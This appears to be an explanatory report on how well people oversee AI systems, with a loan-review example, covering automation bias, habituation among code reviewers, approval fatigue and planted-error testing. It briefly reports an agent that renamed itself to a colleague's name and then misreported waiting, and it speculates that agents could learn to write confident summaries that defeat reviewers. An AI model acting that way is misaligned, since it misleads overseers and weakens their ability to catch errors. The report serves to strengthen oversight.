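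Researchers may have disagreed about experts partly because they studied different kinds, which is the explanation Shanteau (1992) gives in *Competence in experts*. Decision researchers mostly looked at people who predict behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive researchers looked at fields such as physics, where the subject matter stays the same. A loan officer does both kinds of work. She predicts behaviour when she judges whether an applicant will repay, but when she compares his declared income with his bank deposits, she is answering a stable question with a definite answer.

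### How overlap hides the factors an expert uses

Shanteau had also helped produce evidence that experts use many factors. *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis* (Beckstead, 2007) describes a 1978 study in which Shanteau and Ruth Phelps asked seven livestock judges to rate the breeding quality of young female pigs. In one part, the judges rated 128 written descriptions, each listing 11 characteristics that the researchers had varied independently. In the other part, the judges rated eight photographs, scored each pig on the same 11 characteristics, and then repeated both steps.

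Statistical tests indicated that the judges used an average of 10.1 characteristics when judging pigs from descriptions and only 0.9 when judging from photographs. Phelps and Shanteau's explanation was that characteristics tend to go together in real pigs, so a judge who considers all of them can seem to use only one.

A simple calculation shows how this happens. Suppose that a judge gives 11 characteristics equal weight, and that every pair of them has the same correlation, c. The correlation between any one characteristic and the judge's overall rating is then

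√[(1 + 10c) / 11]

If the characteristics are unrelated (c = 0), this comes to 0.30, and a researcher can see that no single one explains the ratings. If c is 0.8, it comes to 0.90, so one characteristic predicts the ratings almost as well as all 11 together, although the judge's method has not changed.

The same overlap would let a judge look at one characteristic, ignore the other ten and give much the same ratings. Relying on one factor gives different results from weighing several only when factors that normally agree conflict. An officer who relies on declared income alone will miss the clerk's mistake in the roofer's file, which an officer who also considers the roofer's deposits can catch. A manager who wants to know which method an officer uses therefore needs files in which such factors conflict.

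### Why counts of factors are unreliable

Beckstead doubts that overlap explains the livestock result. The judges gave 128 ratings of descriptions but only 16 of photographs, and a statistical test is much more likely to miss a real effect in a small sample. He found that many characteristics were more strongly related to the ratings of photographs than to the ratings of descriptions, even though their effect on the photograph ratings was not statistically significant.

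For example, a simple correlation has to exceed about 0.17 to be statistically significant at the 5% level with 128 ratings, but about 0.50 with 16. A characteristic with a correlation of 0.40 would therefore count as "used" with 128 ratings and "not used" with 16, even if the judge gave it the same weight both times.

The choice of significance level can also change the count. Beckstead cites a study of 26 psychiatrists who decided whether to prescribe a drug based on eight symptoms. They used an average of 2.4 symptoms when the level was set at 5%, 1.9 at 1% and 1.0 at 0.1%.

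The test may also count more factors for an expert than for a novice when both use the same ones, if the expert applies her weights more steadily. In an experiment with 160 cases and 19 factors, a factor that explained 0.8% of the variation in a judge's ratings could pass the test if a weighted sum of the factors explained 90% of the variation. If the weighted sum explained only 50%, as it might for a less steady judge, the factor would need to explain 3.9%.

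These problems leave the argument between the two positions open. They also mean that a bank should not conclude from a statistical analysis of past decisions that its senior lenders really use only two factors, and cut the screen to those two. It could instead give the lenders pairs of files that differ in one fact, such as whether the applicant is a roofer or an office clerk. If a lender always makes the same decision on both files, she is probably not using the applicant's trade.

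### When guidance gets in an expert's way

Help that a novice needs can burden an expert. John Sweller, Slava Kalyuga and other educational psychologists called this the expertise reversal effect. A written explanation reduces the load on a beginner's working memory by supplying connections that the beginner has not yet stored as a chunk. An expert who already has the chunk still has to read the explanation, compare it with what she knows and work out whether it adds anything, which takes up working memory she could have used on the case.

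A trainee reviewing the roofer's file may need a note about seasonal income, but the experienced lender does not. If every file for a seasonal trade carries the same note, she has to read past it to find what is unusual. The bank could collapse the note and let her open it, but she may then miss the one case in which it contains something new. The research behind the effect comes from teaching, where an expert who skips an explanation usually loses nothing.

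Similarly, asking people to deliberate may help only if they have knowledge to deliberate with. In 2010, Sílvia Mamede and colleagues tested the theory of unconscious thought on doctors and medical students who diagnosed cases. Their main result, given in the paper's title, was that conscious thought beats deliberation without attention, "at least when you are an expert". This goes against the common advice that beginners should think hard and experts should trust their instincts. It fits Zhang's finding that people who had already made their own choice still gave up correct answers when the images were demanding.

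Mamede's participants diagnosed the cases without an AI system, so the result applies only indirectly to the bank. It suggests that a worked judgement may achieve little if the officer assigned to it knows nothing about seasonal trades.

### Experts who receive wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) also compared radiologists with different amounts of experience in their mammogram study, which the European Data Protection Supervisor cites as evidence of automation bias. The table shows how often each group chose the right category, using figures from *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 experiments.

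| Radiologists | AI suggestion correct | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the most experienced group was right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still got more than half of the mammograms wrong.

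The less experienced radiologists were more likely to accept an AI suggestion that put a patient in too high a risk category, but all three groups were about equally likely to go along with the AI when it missed something.

The study is three years old, and radiologists' tools have changed since then. But it measured how people respond to a wrong suggestion, and better tools do not necessarily improve that response.

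Other studies in the review show a similar pattern. In 2018, Bond and colleagues tested 30 doctors on heart tracings. Incorrect automated diagnoses reduced accuracy from 85% to 42% among doctors training as heart specialists, and from 86% to 27% among the others. In 2021, Gaube and colleagues ran an experiment with 138 radiologists and 127 other physicians. The radiologists rated advice as lower in quality when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but they still relied on it. An expert who says she distrusts the model may therefore follow it as often as her colleagues do.

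Experts can also rely too little on the AI. Küper and colleagues found in 2025 that, among 223 dermatologists, those with more experience tended to rely more on their own judgement, which helps when the AI is wrong but hurts when it is right. In a 2023 study by Selten and colleagues, 124 police officers mostly followed recommendations that matched their own judgement and showed no sign of automation bias. A lender who behaved like this would rarely accept a bad refusal that she disagreed with, but she would also reject correct recommendations based on something she had missed.

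Romeo and Conti conclude that professional experience is the most important protection against automation bias. The evidence supports preferring experienced reviewers, but based on the mammogram figures, a hospital that relied on experience alone would still have let through more than half of the AI's errors.

### Physicians overseeing a diagnostic AI

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at Google tested a fuller kind of expert review, in which an AI system prepared the whole case. The system, a version of their medical AI AMIE, questions a patient by text but must not give medical advice. It then writes a note with a proposed diagnosis and treatment plan. A physician reads the note alongside the full conversation, edits it, and decides whether to send the result to the patient.

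Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, 20 early-career physicians and a group of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the AI's job under the same rules. The 20 overseeing physicians had a median of 12 years' experience, had supervised staff before, and did not know whether a person or the AI had prepared each case.

Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing the AI's cases than physicians in an earlier study spent on full consultations by text. They took slightly longer to review the AI's cases than those prepared by people, probably because the AI's notes were wordier. When physicians edited those notes, they often cut text, including the AI's justification for its list of possible diagnoses. This could be expertise reversal, since an experienced doctor may not need a paragraph on why a cough and a fever suggest pneumonia. Or physicians may not want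 such reasoning in a patient's record.

The time saved did not bring better diagnoses. According to independent physicians who rated the notes before and after editing, the overseers' edits had the following effects on diagnostic quality:

| Who prepared the case | Scenarios in which edits improved the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| AI system | 4 of 60 |
| Early-career physicians | 12 of 60 |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 10 of 60 |

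For the AI's cases, edits made the diagnosis worse in 13 scenarios, about three times as often as they made it better.

These experts evidently could improve a diagnosis, because they did so more often when people had prepared the case. By an automatic rating, the AI's leading diagnosis was right in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the early-career physicians and 63.3% for the nurses and assistants, so the experts had less to correct. That still leaves about 11 wrong diagnoses in 60. As a system improves, its reviewers have to find fewer errors among more correct answers.

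Some errors were hard to see in the material the physicians had. Each scenario came with ten warning signs that a good interviewer should ask about, and the AI covered an average of 64% of them, more than either human group. To catch an omission, the overseer had to notice that a question was missing from the conversation, as the loan officer has to notice that nobody asked the roofer about future work. Overseers could request a follow-up consultation if they thought they needed more information. They accepted the AI's message to the patient, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios.

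Vedadi and colleagues did not include inexperienced overseers, so their study cannot show how much experience contributed. They also warn that it does not copy normal practice and probably underestimates what clinicians can do, since the overseers used an unfamiliar screen and could not question the patients themselves. Even so, experienced physicians who could read the full conversation did not reliably improve the AI's diagnoses, so a bank should not assume that its senior lenders would reliably improve an AI's decisions.

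### Juniors and seniors with the same tool

Seniority may also change how people use a tool. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested a program called AICare with 16 clinicians in China. Thirteen worked in nephrology and predicted whether dialysis patients would die within a year. The other three, in obstetrics, estimated the risk of premature birth in multiple pregnancies.

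AICare shows a patient's predicted risk as a curve over time, with a list of the factors behind it and a summary written by a language model. Each clinician assessed five real past patients with AICare and five with a plain digital summary of the same kind of records. The researchers included some patients whose risk AICare had predicted incorrectly.

Across all 16 people, the tool lowered the average workload rating from 47.5 to 41.6 out of 100 and raised confidence from 3.3 to 3.7 out of 5. Both changes were statistically significant. The researchers could compare accuracy for eight people, and it did not change significantly.

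| Measure | Seniors without AI | Seniors with AI | Juniors without AI | Juniors with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (9 seniors, 7 juniors) | 44.4 | 38.4 | 51.5 | 45.7 |
| Confidence (9 seniors, 7 juniors) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Seconds per case (9 seniors, 3 juniors) | 114 | 132 | 111 | 75 |
| Correct assessments (5 seniors, 3 juniors) | 56% | 80% | 73% | 60% |

Workload ratings fell by almost the same amount in both groups, about six points. Zhu and colleagues describe the fall as especially marked among juniors because only the juniors' fall was statistically significant.

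Screen recordings of 12 of the clinicians showed a clearer contrast. Seniors paused over points on the risk curve to inspect the values 2.1 times on average, and juniors 0.6 times. Seniors also moved between a patient's history and current state 1.7 times, compared with 0.4 for juniors. Zhu and colleagues conclude that seniors tested the program's reasoning, while juniors used it as a framework for their own. They see a risk that juniors will treat the output as a conclusion that someone has already checked.

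That risk is plausible, since the juniors became faster and more confident while their accuracy appeared to fall. But there were only three juniors, and each judged five cases in each condition, so the fall from 73% to 60% is a drop from 11 right answers out of 15 to nine. The seniors' improvement, from 14 right answers out of 25 to 20, was not significant either.

The labels are also doubtful. Zhu and colleagues define juniors as people with five years' experience or less, but only one of the eight clinicians in the accuracy comparison had that little experience. The other two "juniors" were probably the group's two nurses, who each had 11 to 15 years. The juniors' times and checking behaviour seem to come from the same three people. The apparent differences between novices and experts may therefore be partly differences between nurses and doctors.

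In the interviews, too, staff with and without senior posts found faults, each of a different kind. A chief physician noticed that the written summary listed digestive disease as a risk when its recorded value was zero. One of the nurses suspected that the program put too much weight on uric acid, and a junior doctor pointed out that it could not detect swelling or a change in a patient's mental state.

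### Knowing the subject and knowing the model's faults

An expert lender knows about borrowers but may know nothing about the model. A reviewer can use both kinds of knowledge, as the errors in the roofer's case show.

| Error | Knowledge of lending | Knowledge of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income in the box for annual income | Few working roofers live on 3,000 a year | Clerks often confuse the two boxes |
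| Deduction for a fall in income | Roofers earn less every winter | The model treats a fall in the same way for every trade |
| Missing contract | Signed work for the spring makes repayment more likely | The model has no data on future work |

The officer uses her knowledge of lending to judge that the refusal is probably wrong, and her knowledge of the model to decide where to look. Someone who knew only the model could pick out every seasonal worker's file as suspicious, but could not say which applicants would repay.

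Experiments suggest that reviewers who know the subject are less likely to follow wrong AI advice. Romeo and Conti describe a 2024 study of 210 nurses and physicians who assessed wounds with AI advice, in which people trained in wound care agreed less often with wrong recommendations. In a smaller 2022 experiment, closer to the bank's problem, Dikmen and Burns had 40 university students evaluate loans with an AI system's help. Those who received information about the subject relied less on the system's wrong predictions. So the bank can put some of an expert's knowledge on the screen, at least for officers who lack it.

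General knowledge of AI seems to help only when people have a lot of it. Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 people in 2024 on identifying aircraft with AI advice. People who knew very little about AI tended to reject the advice, while those who knew a moderate amount relied on it too much. The most knowledgeable struck the best balance between rejecting the advice and over-relying on it. The study compared people who already differed in how much they knew, so it cannot show what a training course would do, but it gives reason to doubt that a short introduction to AI would make officers better reviewers.

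A warning about a particular system's errors may be more useful. In a 2023 study by Kupfer and colleagues, 93 people selected job candidates with the help of an AI system. Those who knew the system could make mistakes checked its recommendations more thoroughly, and people who checked more thoroughly tended to make better decisions. Stressing their responsibility for the outcome had no significant effect on how much they checked.

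To review individual files, the bank should look first for officers who know lending, and then tell them what they need to know about the model. It can list the model's known faults on a page and update it when the model changes, but it cannot write down everything an officer has learned from 20 years of dealing with tradesmen. The list will also be incomplete, and an officer can recognise an unrecorded fault only if she knows what a sensible decision would look like. The priorities are different for the people who examine the model before it goes into use, because they have to find faults that would affect thousands of applicants and can ask a lender what those faults mean.

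### What to check before assigning an expert

Seniority is a poor guide to who can do this work. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus among researchers since the 1990s that expertise in decisions exists but develops only under certain conditions. The bank should therefore ask whether a lender gained her experience under Kahneman and Klein's conditions of a regular environment and good feedback.

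An expert reviewer's experience should come from the kind of case she will review. A lender who has spent 20 years on mortgages for salaried staff may be a novice with roofers, and more dangerous than a trainee if nobody questions her. She should also have seen how her decisions turned out. Lenders learn which borrowers recover from a bad winter by managing loans they have approved, and cannot learn it from years of upholding refusals.

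Before assigning her, the bank should compare her decisions on old cases when she sees a correct score and when she sees a wrong one. Testing how well she judges applicants unaided is not enough, because the radiologists in the three groups differed mainly when the AI was wrong. The bank should also check how often she overturns correct decisions, since the overseeing physicians made the AI's diagnoses worse overall.

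The reviewer needs to know the model's known faults and which facts it never receives. The bank can ask her to name them. If she has reviewed an older version, she should also know what has changed, or she may keep correcting an error the developers have fixed.

The bank should then check that the job lets an expert reviewer use what she knows. She may want to hide the explanations that trainees rely on, and she may need more time than they do. The seniors in the AICare study spent 132 seconds on a case with the tool, while the juniors spent 75. If the bank based its daily quota on the faster group's pace, a senior lender could meet it only by skipping some of her checks.

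## Reviewing many decisions and long agent runs

A senior lender who can catch the error in the roofer's file may still miss it if the file is the hundredth of the day. Most files in the queue may be easy, but she has to give the last one as much attention as the first. The bank may also ask her to oversee an AI agent, a system that plans a step, takes it, checks the result and repeats until it has finished the task. An agent's run is a single long case, and nobody can list its relevant factors in advance.

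The people in the studies below oversaw AI output, so the evidence is closer to the officer's job than most research on factors. However, they checked software or tutoring conversations, not decisions about applicants.

### What a reviewer has to remember about an agent's run

Suppose an agent handles the roofer's whole application in 50 steps. It asks him for documents, reads his bank statements, fills in the form, runs the scoring model and drafts a letter of refusal. At step 9, it enters his monthly income as his annual income. Each step after that looks reasonable, and the letter at step 50 mentions only a low score.

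To judge the letter, the officer has to remember what the bank wanted, what the agent planned to do, what it has already done and what the application now contains. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current interfaces are not designed to support this load on working memory. The factors also interact, because whether step 30 is right may depend on what the agent recorded at step 9. The bank cannot rank the steps before the run happens, as it could rank the 40 factors on its form by how well they predict repayment.

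In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model read the full logs of 95 failed runs by teams of agents and trace each failure to its earliest cause. In the 88 runs from the larger of their two collections, the error occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In a 50-step run, that would mean an error at step 9 and a visible failure about 33 steps later.

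In 72% of the failed runs, the log already contained something that contradicted the error, but the agents acted on it in only seven runs. A person reading the log might have noticed the contradiction, though Wang and colleagues did not test this. Their only human check of the AI's annotations was to compare the starting points it marked with existing human labels for the decisive mistake. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of runs.

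The number of steps is a poor guide to how hard a run is to review. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Renaming the account and sending the question were the only two of its 98 actions that changed anything outside the agent. A supervisor who checked halfway through would have seen a sensible message about waiting, and would have needed to know about both actions to realise that no reply was coming.

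### Seven months of code reviews

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied how people's reviews of AI agents' work changed as they reviewed more of it. On GitHub, a site for sharing software, an agent can propose a change to a program, and a person can approve it, ask for changes or just comment. The researchers collected 11,429 reviews, made over about seven months by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such proposals, and put each person's reviews in chronological order.

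| Measure | Reviews compared | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | First and last tenth | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Approved | First and second half | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Changes requested | First and second half | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | First and last tenth | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Median time from proposal to review | First and second half | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

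The best-known result, a rise of 14.5 percentage points in approvals, compares the first and last tenths of the reviewers' experience. Between the first and second halves, approvals rose by only 6.7 points. The two figures are consistent, since the approval rate averages about 29% over the first five tenths and 37% over the last five, but the smaller one better describes the change in a typical reviewer. Approval rates rose for 52% of the reviewers, fell for 28% and stayed the same for 20%.

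Over the same period, comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Yu and colleagues conclude that habituation is the most likely explanation, meaning that reviewers inspected less after repeated good experiences. They also consider that reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents deserved more trust, or that a growing backlog may have pushed reviewers towards approval.

### Did scrutiny fall, or was trust earned?

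The main evidence for habituation comes from the reviewers' comments. Reviewers whose approval rates rose the most also tended to cut their comments the most (a correlation of −0.56). Yu and colleagues argue that people who had simply learned to trust the agents would have approved more but inspected as closely as before.

A comment is not a measure of inspection, though. People often comment because they have found a problem, so if the agents' code improved, equally careful reviewers would approve more of it and comment less. Suppose that reviewers always left 1.4 comments on a proposal they did not approve and none on one they did. With the approval rates in the table, comments per review would be

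first tenth: 1.4 × (1 − 0.279) ≈ 1.01

last tenth: 1.4 × (1 − 0.424) ≈ 0.81

The result is close to the actual fall from 1.01 to 0.79, even though nobody in this example has become less careful. The assumption is extreme, because people sometimes comment on code they approve. Still, the example shows that the fall in comments may result largely from the rise in approvals, so it adds little independent evidence of carelessness.

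The longer wait for a review is also ambiguous, because it is measured from when the agent submitted the change, not from when the reviewer started reading. A 13-hour wait may include a night's sleep and only two minutes of reading.

Other comparisons rule out some simpler explanations. In January 2025, reviewers approved 31% of the agents' proposals and 38% of those written by people in the same projects. By June, the approval rate had risen to about 39% for agents' proposals and fallen to 29% for people's, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The proposals had not become shorter either. But improvements in the agents would produce the same pattern, and all four of the main agents received updates during 2025.

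Yu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of experience from the effect of time, and found that approvals followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the date. This is some evidence against the idea that better software alone explains the pattern. Earned trust could still be part of the explanation, because people come to trust a tool, or learn which tasks to give it, by using it.

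The study shows that these reviewers approved more of the agents' work as they gained experience, but not more of the human work. It did not measure the code's quality, so it cannot show whether they let more faults through. Similarly, if a bank's officers went from upholding 70% of refusals to upholding 85%, the cause could be tired officers or a model that no longer penalised roofers every winter. To find out, the bank would need to know which refusals were wrong, or show the same file to officers at different stages of experience.

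*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports data from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, suggesting that experienced users let agents act without approval more often but also interrupt them more often. This gives some support to the idea of earned trust, since people who had merely stopped paying attention would be unlikely to interrupt more. But an interruption shows only that the user noticed something, and the data come from a company that sells the agents.

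### When people stop checking

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times they had accepted its work without checking it carefully. Most could give a reason. They checked less when little was at stake, they were short of time or the system had already done well several times. One described checking the work at first, then deciding to let the system continue unchecked.

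Some of these decisions were deliberate, and participants saw a benefit in saving time for other work. In other cases, people realised only afterwards that they had stopped checking. One noticed after an AI system cited an article that did not exist. A person could stay busy approving steps and typing "this did not work, fix this" without reading what the agent had done.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers and found that some took the shortcut of treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The developers also did much of their oversight before any code existed, by limiting what the agent could do and working out a plan with it. The code reviews on GitHub would not show that earlier work, so a developer who leaves fewer review comments may have done more of the oversight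 beforehand.

Both sets of interviews rely on what people remember and are willing to admit. They help explain why people stop checking, but interviews with 29 people cannot show how often they stop or how many errors result.

### Checking without finding the error

In Dissanayake and colleagues' main experiment, 36 people used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it failed a set of automatic tests, and a message explained the fault. In the last two, it had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the tests. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

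Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects that had a result. The number of tasks that reached each stage shows that participants made at least some effort in most of the failures.

| Stage | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
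| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more defects in other ways. The largest loss came between the first and second stages, where people reran an example they had been given or asked the agent to "check" its own work. In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. A loan officer who recalculates the roofer's score has the same problem, because the sum will be correct even though the income is wrong.

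Participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but people with more experience of AI agents did no better than others. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Part of the difference must be the time it took to make the repair, so the bank could not conclude that spending five more minutes per file would lead people to fix the defects they had missed.

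Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round of three tasks and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. Everyone received this feedback, so the improvement may have come from the feedback, practice or both. A visible failure may also have made people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases involved only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

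Each task required a single function, so the experiment resembles a queue of short cases more than a 50-step run. Four of the six tasks began with faulty code, so participants had more reason to stay alert than an officer whose model is seldom wrong.

### A manageable workload that people still disliked

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant that helped 159 students with statistics exercises. Each tutor had to read at least five of the assistant's conversations a week and comment on how it should have behaved. If every tutor did the minimum for 12 weeks and no two read the same conversation, they would cover 8 × 5 × 12 = 480 of the 2,493 interactions, or about 19%.

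The tutors generally found this amount of work manageable, but they described it as repetitive and "like a chore". They could not tell whether their comments changed anything, because the lecturer used the comments to update the assistant only once. One said the work was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". The tutors also disagreed about what the assistant should do, and one noticed that he had treated the same behaviour as a problem in one conversation but not in another.

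In the ninth week, the researchers made six changes, most of them new features on the tutors' screen. The tutors liked a filter that let them choose which conversations to read and a page for sharing interesting ones with each other. They also suggested grouping similar conversations so one comment could cover them all. They still had doubts about whether the work mattered.

With eight participants and only about three weeks of the new screen, the study is better for suggesting ideas than for testing them. It did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught. But it suggests that lowering the number of cases may not be enough to keep people engaged. The loan officer may also need to hear what happened to the refusals she overturned. The bank has to decide what counts as a wrong refusal, because changing the screen does not settle that question.

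### Does overseeing agents weaken the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer". They say the amount of information an agent produces and the number of approvals it requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Over time, people who leave the work to agents also lose practice at it, so they become less able to notice when something is wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because people who have lost practice on routine work still have to step in when the work is hardest.

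They add a possible third stage. If developers train agents on people's approvals, and tired people approve whatever sounds confident, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Reviewers would then find it even harder to notice faults.

The paper argues a position and reports no new experiment. It draws on research showing that people defer to automated advice and lose skills they no longer use, and on developers' accounts of losing touch with the code they review. One study it cites found weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model. But writing an essay with AI is different from checking an AI system's work, and weaker connectivity during the task doesn't show lasting harm.

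Applying this research to people who oversee agents is an inference. Mitchell and colleagues cite no study that measured reviewers' unaided ability before and after months of overseeing agents and compared them with a similar group who did not. The code-review data show a change in behaviour, which could happen without any loss of ability. In the 36-person experiment, people who used agents often were no worse at finding defects, although the sample was small and the frequent users may have differed in other ways. The training loop is even more speculative, and the paper calls it "potential".

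One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise as the plan unfolds. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues answer that better interfaces can't shorten reviewers' shifts, and that people still need skill and attention to use the explanations and logs.

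The bank needs different remedies for fatigue and loss of skill. A tired officer may recover fully overnight, but an officer who has spent two years judging applications only with a score may need practice judging them without one.

### Working out how many cases a reviewer can handle

A manager can estimate an officer's capacity from the time a proper review takes. Suppose 120 refusals arrive each day. One in five needs a worked judgement of 12 minutes, and the rest need a quick review of two. If N is the number of files, w the share that need a worked judgement, and a and b the minutes for a worked and a quick review, then

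minutes needed = N × [w × a + (1 − w) × b]

120 × (0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 2) = 480

After breaks, meetings and calls, the officer has 360 minutes a day for reviews. The average file takes four minutes, so she can review 90 of the day's 120 files properly, and the other 30 join a backlog. If the bank insists that she review all 120, the 96 quick files take 192 minutes, which leaves seven minutes for each of the 24 worked judgements instead of the 12 each one needs. She will probably save the other five minutes by skipping something, such as last winter's bank statements.

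The times are invented, and a bank should measure its own on files where officers caught a known error. Average times from ordinary records would be too short if officers had already been skipping checks to keep up. The bank also needs some spare time, because files don't arrive evenly.

Agent runs quickly use up this capacity. At 30 seconds a step, a 50-step run takes 25 minutes to review, so the officer could follow about 14 a day. If she had to approve each step, those runs would send her 700 requests a day. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), prepared for the Australian government, warns of oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene".

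### Fewer requests, samples, groups, rotation and limits

Sending the officer fewer requests can make her review safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that each request uses up attention, so it is safest to send only some of them. Suppose ten of the 700 steps are harmful. If she is asked about all 700, she may get so tired that she catches only 30% of the harmful ones, which is three. If software sends her just 60 requests, including eight of the harmful steps, and she catches 75% of those, she stops six. But the benefit depends on how well the bank chooses the requests. If the 60 included only three of the harmful steps, she would stop about two.

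Asking a person only about actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a letter, would limit the damage but could miss many ordinary mistakes. In 92 of Wang and colleagues' 95 failed runs, no action touched a shared or outside system, so this rule would not have triggered a review. The agents were mostly answering questions in test environments, which partly explains the figure. Half of the errors in the larger collection had entered by 18% of the way through the run, so the bank could add an early check of the facts the agent has recorded. The officer would then see the roofer's income beside his deposits at step 10, before the agent had relied on the income figure. The page should draw on the agent's log, because an AI-written summary may leave out the step that matters.

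Sampling saves the most time, and it made the tutors' workload manageable. The officer could spend 12 minutes on each of the 24 difficult files and use the remaining 72 minutes to review a random 36 of the 96 easier ones. The bank could then estimate how often the model is wrong on easy files. Sampling would not help an applicant who was wrongly refused and whose file was among the other 60, so it cannot replace individual review where the law or the bank's own rules require it.

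When files are grouped by risk, a reviewer still sees every file but spends more time on some than others. The 480 minutes above assume this grouping; spending 12 minutes on every file would take 1,440. The danger is that a file is put in the wrong group. Grouping by similarity, which the tutors suggested, reduces repeated thinking. The officer could examine 20 refusals of seasonal workers together and recognise the same faulty deduction in all of them. But she could also apply one conclusion to all 20 and miss the man whose income fell because he had lost his largest customer. Mitchell and colleagues similarly suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work before a person reviews it as a whole, which means the person doesn't have to judge each step out of context.

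Rotating reviewers does not reduce the total review time. Yu and colleagues recommend rotation so that no one person reviews too much of the agents' work, and they also recommend a second look at long strings of approvals, but they tested neither. Rotation might help if reviewers had become careless, but if they had learned what the agents did well, it would replace them with people who had not. Handing over in the middle of an agent's run would also force the next officer to reconstruct the goal, the plan and the earlier actions. Rotating the officer between kinds of work would make more sense, and Mitchell and colleagues propose alternating between tasks with and without AI. Judging applications without the model's score one morning a week would give her a rest from checking it and keep her in practice.

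A limit on the number of files an officer reviews protects the time for each one, provided the bank deals with the excess. If there are 120 refusals a day and the limit is 90, the bank must employ more officers, make applicants wait or refuse fewer people automatically. Otherwise, the backlog grows by 150 files a week, and officers will feel the same pressure to hurry. The limit should be in minutes instead of files, because 90 difficult files take much longer to review than 90 easy ones. Even with a sensible limit, an officer may not use the time well, which is one reason to include planted errors in the queue.

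The bank can also reduce the number of difficult files. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automatic checks for anything that does not need human judgement. Comparing declared income with bank deposits is one such check. Suppose this check and a correction to the winter deduction halve the share of files that need a worked judgement, from 20% to 10%. The average review then takes 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 2 = 3 minutes, so 120 files take all of the officer's 360 minutes. She still has no spare time on a busy day, but she can read the roofer's bank statements and finish the queue.

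## Testing whether the review catches errors

An officer with enough time to read the roofer's bank statements may still uphold his refusal. The bank could use a checklist to see whether its officers have been trained and warned about automation bias, and whether they can reverse a decision. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* points out that a checklist takes little work, but that a bank can complete one without learning whether the review works. The paper also describes a test in which people oversee a system for a set time while testers count how many faulty outputs they detect and override. Such a test could reveal that well-trained officers miss half of the model's mistakes, which a checklist would not. But it takes far more work and expertise, and it is unclear how often a bank would have to repeat it as its model and staff change.

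### Planting errors in the queue

A planted error is a test case, with an AI decision known to be wrong, that the bank puts among the real cases. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), suggests a similar test, which it calls "mystery shopping", in its guidance *Human review*. An organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful.

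*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) sets out a more detailed protocol for testing how well AI systems judge scientific work. The tester establishes the right answer independently, keeps a verified copy, and makes one known change. Nobody has tried this on loan officers, but a bank could adapt it as follows:

1. Take an old application that the bank approved and the customer repaid. Ask two senior lenders to read it without the score and confirm that approval was right.
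2. Make one change that leads the model to refuse, such as entering the monthly income as the annual income. Leave the bank statements as they were, so that an officer can find the mistake.
3. Choose similar applications that the model refuses and both lenders would refuse too. Without these, the bank could not tell a careful officer from one who overturns everything.
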